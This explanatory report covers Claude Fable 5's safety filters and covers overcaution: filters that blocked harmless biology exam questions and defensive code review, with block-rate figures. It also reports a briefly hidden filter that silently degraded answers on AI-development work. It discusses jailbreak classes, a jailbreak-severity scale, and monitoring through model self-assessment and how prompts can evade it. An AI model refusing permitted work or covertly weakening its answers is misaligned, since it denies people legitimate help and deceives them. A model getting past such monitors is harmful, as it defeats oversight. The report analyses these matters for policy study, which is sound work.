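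Outside security experts who spoke up mostly took Anthropic's side. More than 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that security research should be used to improve products, not as a reason to ban them. The first signatory, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, told a reporter, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." Many of the signatories lead teams that would use Fable 5 for defence, so they had something to lose from the ban, but they are also the people best placed to judge whether the output was routine. The trade site Techzine called the bypass minor at most, but admitted it knew little about the details.

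Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. That is probably right, since some bypass always exists. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

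The government also did not treat companies alike. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that spring was far broader than anything reported about Fable 5, yet an official said the administration did not intend to act against other companies' products. UK AISI had reported its findings to OpenAI so that it could fix the problem, and the model beneath Fable 5 was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. These differences might justify the unequal treatment, but nobody had written down how to weigh such factors.

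### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it sorted jailbreaks into three kinds according to what they release.

A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter was meant to block only as a precaution. Fable 5's filter has a wide safety margin, so a user who bypasses it may get a list of ordinary flaws in a web page's code, which other chatbots would have provided anyway. Anthropic classes Amazon's bypass as minor.

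A narrow harmful jailbreak releases only one kind of output that the filter is meant to block. It might produce working exploits for a single type of flaw and fail on everything else. Anthropic usually rates the severity of these jailbreaks as low to moderate because an attacker needs help with many different steps.

A universal jailbreak would work for break-ins, ransomware and data theft alike. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

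Whether a bypass counts as "universal" depends on how many questions it must answer. One that answered seven of eight would pass FAR.AI's three-quarters test but fall short of the full set that Anthropic looked for in its own bounty programmes. Anthropic started industry talks after the withdrawal, partly to settle on one definition, as Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

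### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

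- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is only sometimes right scores lower, since the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
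- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

The scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain scores 0, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of other factors.

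*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields a textbook example of SQL injection, an old technique for inserting commands into a website's database, is CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's findings, the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market would also be CJS-0 or close to it.

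### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of servers used. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on those servers. The hypothetical example compares a jailbroken model that finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, with one that finds it today.

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
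|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, more if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on how much skill the technique takes | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on whether the technique is public | Not scored |
| Result | Above CJS-0 | CJS-0 |

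The model does exactly the same thing in both columns. Only the rest of the world has changed, and the rating changes with it.

That is the right way to decide how urgently to repair a filter, since there is little point in an emergency fix for a bypass that only gives attackers what every scanner already does. But it means that ratings go out of date quickly. In September 2026, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to Claude Mythos at writing exploits in tests described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On a benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 runs and Mythos produced 56. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to write such exploits in June would have given attackers a rare capability. Three months later, the gain to be scored would have been much smaller, at least for attackers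 who could afford to run GLM-5.3, even though the danger to Chrome's users would have been no smaller.

One company's lax safeguards can therefore lower the severity ratings for jailbreaks of other companies' models. The scoring can also become circular. Suppose two equally capable models have strong filters and somebody finds a jailbreak for each. If scorers count the other jailbroken model as an existing tool, each jailbreak adds nothing to what the other already provides, and both rate CJS-0. To avoid this, scorers would have to compare each jailbreak with what other models provide when their filters are working, but the draft doesn't spell this out.

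### What the sum can hide

Adding scores together can rank a narrow jailbreak that does enormous damage below a broad one that helps attackers only a little. Two invented jailbreaks show how. The first finds one unknown, critical flaw in software that banks everywhere use, and a researcher keeps the technique secret. The second is a public prompt that saves attackers a little time on many tasks. Capability gain is scored up to 4, and suppose for simplicity that the other axes are too.

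| | Secret technique, one critical flaw | Public prompt, many small gains |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 13 |

The public prompt scores more than twice as high as the banking flaw, though most people would worry more about the flaw. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because a single 0 would make the whole product 0.

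Anthropic anticipated this. The total is only a floor, and the scorer may raise the final level above it but never lower it. The draft lists three reasons for doing so:

- the jailbreak has produced something severe by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable;
- there is no quick fix;
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

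The first reason covers the banking flaw exactly. So the scale can deal with a narrow catastrophe, but only if the person using it decides to, and the rating then depends on that person's judgment rather than the arithmetic.

### Who does the scoring?

A company has plenty to gain from rating a bypass of its own model as minor. It avoids an emergency, an awkward conversation with officials and a stricter filter that annoys customers. In June, Anthropic also had a stock market listing to protect, as it had filed for one confidentially only weeks before. Researchers and governments have reasons to rate a bypass as more serious, because researchers get more credit for the finding and governments get a better argument for stepping in.

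The rule against lowering a total limits how far a company can change the result afterwards, but the company can still skew the scores that go into it. Capability gain matters most because a 0 there ends the process. That score depends on which rival tools the scorer counts as widely available and how hard the scorer tries to get the same result from them. A company can also hold the rating down by persuading the finder not to publish, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability. Secrecy may also be the safest choice until the bypass is fixed, so it is hard to tell whether a company that asks for it is being careful or protecting itself.

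Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, compares the scheme with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale the software industry has used for nearly two decades. Its author warns that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own flaws. He would rather place it with an independent body such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. He discloses that he is a founding member of that project.

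His other lesson from CVSS is that a severity score leaves out context. US agencies long set repair deadlines by CVSS score, and the federal cybersecurity agency has now replaced that rule, partly because the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Jailbreak scores leave out context too. A technique that is a nuisance on a customer service chatbot is an emergency on an agent that can change a company's live systems. But a model's developer often can't see what its customers have connected the model to, so the customers would have to adjust the score themselves, and in his experience most organisations won't.

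A government testing body such as CAISI could do the scoring instead. It has no product to protect, it can compare models from several companies, and it had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Its independence from the officials who want an answer is less certain, because it belongs to the department that issued the export order.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than bias. Jassy raised the alarm on a Thursday, and the order went out on Friday. Anthropic's review, which included a comparison of rival models, took about two weeks. A severity rating can influence such a decision only if it is ready within hours, so the comparison models and test tasks probably need to be set up beforehand.

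### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

Anthropic has promised to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is late to start. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The draft sets no severity level at which a model should be taken off the market.

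Anthropic also promised the US government that designated officials will get early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so they can test both before release. It will notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and share each new safeguard for independent testing. Anthropic wants the government to turn such arrangements into regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. Such regulation would have spared it the surprise of June.

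Rivals had reason to be wary. OpenAI was not on the first list of partners, and Techzine warned that letting Anthropic set the starting point for the industry's rules could lock everyone else into them.

In November 2026 the work moved to the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI does belong to. The Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The four axes are nearly the same, each scored from 0 to 3, and the baseline again moves as other tools improve. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards.

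The main change is that capability gain now sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the score. A public prompt that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use, and the secret banking flaw should keep its high rating despite being narrow. This fixes the problem with adding up the scores without relying on anyone's discretion, but it gives even more weight to the axis that is hardest to score fairly.

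The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework until then. If another company's investor called the White House today, officials would still have no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

Even a finished version would leave gaps. It rates only cyberattacks, so there would still be no common measure for a bypass that yielded help with a biological weapon. In its 2026 testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list didn't include xAI, which makes Grok 4.5, the model FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply, or any of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models increasingly set the baseline.

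## What do filters cost people with legitimate work?

Most chatbot users never trigger a weapons or cyber filter, but a virologist may trigger one with most of her questions. Published block rates for Anthropic's filters range from 0.05% to 36%, and all of them can be correct because they measure different things.

### What a block rate counts

In ordinary traffic, Anthropic's first weapons classifiers refused about 0.38% of queries, and its 2026 redesign refused 0.05%. For the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) instead reported that blocks affected less than 5% of sessions. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the blocks cluster. If each session contains 20 queries, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.25% of queries when blocks hit queries at random, but 2.5% when they hit half the queries in each affected session.

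Fable 5's filters also screen for more than the filter with the 0.05% rate, which screened only for CBRN weapons. They cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry in general, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Much of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from a stricter policy.

Both figures are averages over all users, and an average can be low even when the rate for a small profession is very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets a million requests, 200 of them from virologists.

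| Who is asking | Requests | Share blocked | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 200 | 70% | 140 |
| Everyone else | 999,800 | 0.036% | 360 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 500 |

The company could truthfully advertise an overall rate of one in 2,000 while blocking seven in ten of the virologists' requests. If it retrained the filter and removed all 360 blocks in the second row, the overall rate would fall by 72%, but the virologists would be blocked as often as before.

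A filter with a low false positive rate can still make a model useless to legitimate scientists, because the rate doesn't count legitimate work that the filter is meant to block. Anthropic means Fable 5's filter to catch dual-use biology, so the company counts blocking a vaccine researcher as a correct decision. Anthropic can therefore state on one help page that biology is among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates, and also advise against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

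### The biology filter on Fable 5

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, the company instead sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company said it made the change because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and because it had become worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, whereas its earlier filters were aimed mainly at novices.

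Its example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the way the virus's outer shell assembles. Anthropic hadn't trained it for this, yet it did better than specialised protein models. The skill is valuable for gene therapy, but Anthropic fears it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

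Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds two cases in which good and bad purposes require the same work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. It would be reasonable for a filter to flag the early steps of either project.

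Anthropic also had a practical reason to use a crude filter. A precise one takes weeks or months to build, and the company would have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone until then. With a crude filter, it could release the model immediately to people who don't work in biology. Biologists were arguably no worse off, since they still got the model they had been using before the launch.

That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but the aim behind it is open to doubt. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, but states are also the attackers best able to get past a filter or do without the model. The broad block therefore greatly hinders honest biologists while protecting least against the people Anthropic says it is most worried about. It does keep Fable 5's best biology capabilities from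 anyone without a working jailbreak, and Anthropic's tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user help they couldn't find elsewhere.

The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from June 2026, gives an idea of how crude the launch filter was. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for language models, taking the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Each question was sent separately, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Opus 4.8 got the same questions as a control and answered all 120.

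| Subject | Questions Fable 5's filter blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about giraffes and natural selection. Another was about how many phases can exist in equilibrium in a mixture of three components, a standard topic in chemistry courses.

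The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects, and a test with more philosophy questions would have produced a lower rate. The rates for single subjects are more useful but rough. The filter blocked all 15 school biology questions, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. It blocked school biology more often than virology, which the write-up emphasizes, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the filter treated the two subjects alike. The test does clearly show that the filter reacted to the subject of a question and hardly at all to its danger, which fits Anthropic's own description of a near-total block.

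The test covered only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's or Google's filters block a biology student less often. A fair comparison would send the same harmless questions, including some from working professionals, through each company's public product with its filters running, and would count the model's refusals separately from the filter's blocks. The June test could separate the two easily because its control model answered everything.

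The launch filter was in place for about five and a half weeks, not counting the period when export controls kept Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Before releasing the new version on August 6, Anthropic checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

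Anthropic reported that biology fallbacks, where a request goes to a weaker model, dropped by about 85% across its products. People who want help with lab results, symptoms or biology homework should see most of the benefit, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

In August, the 85% figure described all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September version is accurate, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because fallbacks hardly changed for the professional requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Either way, the update resembles the invented example above, in which nearly all the improvement goes to people outside the profession.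 Anyone could check part of the claim by sending the same 120 exam questions again.

### Security researchers and programmers

Security professionals mostly complain that filters interfere with ordinary defensive work. The security news site CyberScoop described one case, based on what the security expert Katie Moussouris learned from a study of Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had shown her. Researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review batches of open-source code with known flaws, and Fable 5 at first refused, though defensive work starts with this kind of review.

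Veracode's *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer* argues that customers paid 67% to 100% more for Fable 5 than for comparable models and got a model "that downgrades itself on precisely the queries a security team needs". Veracode sells code-security products, so it has a stake in how people view AI tools for that work. Anthropic now charges the older model's lower price for answers that the older model writes, which addresses the complaint about price but not the one about quality.

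The filters seem to block requests to perform tasks more than requests for information. In the June test, Fable 5 answered all 15 computer-security questions, though with so few questions the true block rate could be as high as 22%. A student could probably ask what a buffer overflow is and then be blocked when she asks the model to look for one in her own program.

False alarms on routine coding increased in July, when Fable 5 came back with the extra classifier that blocks the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, which mostly affected programmers who had no interest in security.

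The next two releases loosened the filter considerably:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 with broad filters | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Extra cyber classifier | More false alarms in routine coding |
| August 6 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may search for software flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding agent |
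| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Two successive 60% cuts would leave 16% of the cyber blocks users saw in July and August. This estimate is rough because the September figure covers Claude Code sessions and the November figure covers early testing across three products. It also can't be compared with June's level, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many blocks the July classifier added.

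Anthropic says its September safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, but part of that drop came from a change of policy. The company began allowing searches for flaws, some of which it had deliberately blocked in July. Those blocks weren't mistakes under the old rules, so although the distinction hardly matters to users, the 60% figure doesn't measure how much the classifier improved.

According to the November figures, blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology and 55% overall. If these two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity made up about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 and still makes up about two thirds on Fable 5.2. Its share is larger even though biologists have the stricter filter, because there are far more programmers.

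Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, according to Help Net Security. Fable 5.1 also blocked scanning for flaws in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. This matters to anyone who has to check software they bought, because vendors often don't provide the source code.

### How much does a fallback lose?

How much a user loses in a fallback depends on how far apart the two models are at that moment.

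Benchmark scores that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1 allow an estimate of what users lose when a filter passes their request from Fable to Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of long scientific computing tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a difference within the margin of error. A scientist whose request fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August probably lost little on such tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test, so from September a fallback to Opus 5 lost nearly half the successes, and a refusal would have lost all of them. The true loss from fallback may be larger, because Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on, and Opus completed some of the tasks counted in Fable's score.

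Anthropic also published a score for Mythos 5.1 on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mythos solved 60.9% of the tasks, and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter filters, solved 55.8%. Some of that gap could be chance, but it suggests that the filters lower the score by a few points even on a general coding test.

Opus 5 made Fable's filters less of a burden. In *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the education company DeepLearning.AI listed Fable 5's frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions among the complaints that Opus 5 had largely addressed. A user whose work keeps triggering Fable's filter can start with Opus, which is cheaper but has its own filters.

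After a fallback to Opus, the conversation stays there until the user changes it back, and the filter may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and lets them reword the message. Programs that call the model directly get no fallback unless their developer has set one up. In the June test, which ran Claude Code from a script, each block produced an error that mentioned Anthropic's usage policy instead of an answer from Opus. Such an error can halt a job that dozens of other steps depend on, so people who run automated work in the life sciences had reason to avoid Fable 5 altogether.

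Anthropic says it charges for blocked biology requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Charging does make it more expensive to probe the filter with thousands of prompts, but toxicologists doing legitimate work also pay when the filter blocks their requests.

### Silent and announced fallback

For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic had one filter that users weren't supposed to notice. When Fable 5 detected work on developing advanced language models, it would give less effective help. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors. The filter had nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

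Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic had estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations were of average size and sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use the model more than average, which would lower that share, but almost all the affected requests would still have been theirs.

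On June 11 Anthropic apologised and made the filter visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 that it used for biology and cybersecurity. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company said it had hidden the filter because making a visible one robust against probing by attackers takes time. It added that a hidden filter can be narrower and cause very few false positives.

Hiding when a filter fires would make it harder for attackers to work out what it blocks and what it allows. The automated attack that UK AISI published in February 2026 used that signal and needed hundreds of thousands of queries. But hiding the signal would also harm people whose requests the filter never touched. If a company is known to weaken some answers without telling anyone, an engineer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the company weakened the answer on purpose. A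 user who gets a notice can switch models, reword the request or complain. Complaints also help the company, since Anthropic says it uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its filters.

Announcing the fallback is therefore better for filters that catch many honest people, as biology and cyber filters do. Silent fallback is most defensible when almost everyone the filter catches is an attacker, but a company sure of that could ban the accounts instead.

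### Who gets verified access

Better classifiers can't help the people whose requests a company means to block. Their remedy is verified access.

Anthropic has two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program at first gave vetted defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards meant for research and drug development. Each programme loosens filters only in its own field, so a verified virologist's requests for exploits are still blocked. In November 2026, Anthropic invited organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos through these programmes, which it had recently expanded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

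OpenAI vets security professionals through Trusted Access for Cyber. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the settings for vetted defenders allowed far more help with exploits than the standard settings. For biology, OpenAI has a separate program for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and lists biosafety and security controls among the factors the company considers.

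There are also ways around the filters that don't involve vetting a person:

- Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, even if they aren't in the cyber programme. Anthropic restricts what the product does and so has less need to know who is using it.
- Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to run into the biology classifiers might get exemptions.
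- On Opus 5, Anthropic takes account of "trust signals" from the user's account to reduce false positives, with no application needed.

All of these favour people who belong to an institution. A hospital laboratory has a legal name, a biosafety officer and perhaps a contract with the AI company. A self-taught bug hunter has at most a record of past findings, and a student on a penetration-testing course has neither a client nor an employer. Anthropic has said that the looser safeguards are for vetted individuals as well as organisations, so independents aren't excluded in principle, but they have less evidence to offer. A new account also has no history to base trust on.

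Students can sometimes get access through a supervisor. In Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution qualifies and then adds the members of the lab. The plan doesn't loosen any filters, and when it started in August, biologists and chemists on it were still limited to Opus models. The same arrangement would be sensible for verified access, because a university already knows who its students are and can vouch for them, but it wouldn't help people who are learning on their own.

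Access also depends on the country people work in. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was coordinating with the US government to admit others, in the US and abroad. A security team at a European hospital faces the same criminals as an American one, but at that point it could use only Fable with its standard filters or a weaker model. Researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its services have no legitimate access to its models at all.

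Companies have a reason to expand verified access slowly, because criminals may steal the accounts. Based on OpenAI's Astra tests, a thief using a vetted defender's account would get working exploit demonstrations about 38 times as often as with an ordinary account. Criminals already steal AI keys from legitimate businesses, and a programme with 10,000 members gives them many more targets than one with 100. But a smaller programme leaves more defenders with the filtered model, disproportionately those without the backing of a large employer.

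## What does monitoring mean for users' privacy?

A stolen account is hard to recognise one request at a time, because each request might have come from the owner. Over a week the thief's behaviour may differ a good deal from the owner's, but noticing the change requires a record of earlier use. The same is true of an attack split among many agents, such as the one on about 50 organisations described in Anthropic's September threat report. The lead agent in that attack also kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). For this reason, UK AISI advises companies to watch for patterns across their traffic, which means that somebody has to keep conversations and compare them.

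A live filter can forget everything it reads, and monitoring can't. How much privacy a user loses depends on how far a conversation travels:

| What happens to the conversation | What remains afterwards | Who has seen the text |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores it and discards it | Nothing | Nobody |
| The company keeps it, either to compare with others or because of a flag | The text, for days or years | Software only |
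| A reviewer opens it | The text and the reviewer's decision | An employee |
| The company reports it to the police | A police file | Officers, and perhaps a court |

Every live weapons filter could in principle operate as the top row describes. Each row below it gives investigators more information and further reduces the user's privacy.

### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Since June 2026 Anthropic has run a kind of offline monitoring that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, call self-assessment, because the model that held the conversation also judges it. It works in five steps:

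1. The user sends a message and Claude answers as usual.
2. Anthropic's software adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude writes a brief assessment. It covers whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, whether Claude refused, and the reason in one sentence.
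4. The software files the assessment and keeps it out of the conversation, so Claude doesn't read it before its next answer.
5. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is the source for the last two steps and reports that the check adds less than 2% to the computing. The check needs little extra computing because it reuses the processing Claude has already done on the conversation, which the server still holds. A separate model would have to read everything again.

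To train this skill, Anthropic first had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, use the safety rules to write example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, not from the harmful requests and answers that preceded them, so that it wouldn't learn bad behavior. Claude then practiced, with rewards for getting the format, category, refusal and priority right.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't include harmful conversations that both missed.

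In a comparison of four sizes of model at the same false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, as 凤凰网 reports. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, Claude still caught most violations of the missing kind, including more than 80% of the fraud. This is an advantage over a probe, which recognises only the categories it was trained on. But if a system can flag harms nobody listed in advance, it is harder for a company to tell users exactly what the system looks for.

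Self-assessment is poor at stopping attacks in real time. When Anthropic tested it for blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. One reason is that attackers can learn from a block which wording triggered it, then rephrase and try again. Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment only where attackers can't see the result, and relies on its other filters for blocking.

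O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, notes that if a prompt tricks the model into helping, the same model then has to judge whether it should have helped. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt hasn't tricked it. According to Business Today, Anthropic accepts that the self-assessment system may miss harm, especially when users try to get round it. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers, and O'Shei expects that most organisations will want both.

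The cases found so far suggest that monitoring catches misuse the other tools don't. Two of them would not have triggered a weapons filter. One search turned up more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer using Claude through its programming interface, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, monitoring also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

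### Ten thousand harmless conversations in every million

A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. That rate is twenty times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final weapons filter refused.

As with a live filter, most flags would be wrong. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful and the test result carried over, self-assessment would flag 78 of them, but under 1% of all its flags would be correct. Anthropic may run the system at a stricter setting than the one it tested, and it presumably reads only the flagged conversations with high priority scores. That helps privacy, since most flagged conversations would go unread. But each still has a note attached that describes a suspected harm, and the user doesn't know the note exists.

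Grouping flags by account removes many of the accidental ones. If 1% of harmless conversations are wrongly flagged and the mistakes are independent, a person with 20 harmless conversations in a day has about a 1.7% chance of getting two or more wrong flags. But an organisation with 10,000 conversations a day would normally get about 100, so the system has to compare the number of flags with the amount of use.

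Mistaken flags on the same user aren't independent. A crime novelist may be flagged as regularly as a virologist whose work keeps setting off a biology filter. If the novelist's subject matter has a one-in-three chance of triggering a flag in each conversation, the chance of at least two flags over ten conversations is about 90%.

Anthropic says self-assessment collects no extra data, because Claude has already processed the conversations under the existing rules. This is true of the conversations, but the assessment is a new record about the user, and a flag can change how long the text is kept. Business Today notes that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy allowed it to keep flagged text for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven.

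### A promise to keep nothing

Many businesses had bought access to AI models on the condition of zero data retention, meaning the provider discards prompts and answers after analysing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms wanted this most.

On June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies this rule on every platform that offers the models. Anthropic says it does this to detect attacks made of hundreds of near-identical attempts, and spying or extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests. Employees can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic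 deletes the text after 30 days unless the system has flagged the conversation or the law requires the company to keep it.

The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data retention policy, and that its business could suffer if competitors didn't adopt similar policies. Competitors didn't follow. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August.

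Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers mostly accepted the security argument but faced legal and contractual obstacles. When they add a company that stores sensitive data, they have to tell every client and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal papers, inside financial information or reports on drug safety, and Anthropic's reviewers aren't among those allowed.

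Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September and opened as a public beta on November 23, tries to avoid this by changing where the data is stored. The conversations still exist for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If it finds any, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which lists the kind of harm, the case's status and the conversations' identifiers, but none of their text. The customer's security team looks up the conversations, decides what to do and reports back, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the conversations.

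| | Zero data retention | 30-day rule of June 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text goes after the answer | Nowhere | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's own storage |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Nobody | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer's staff |
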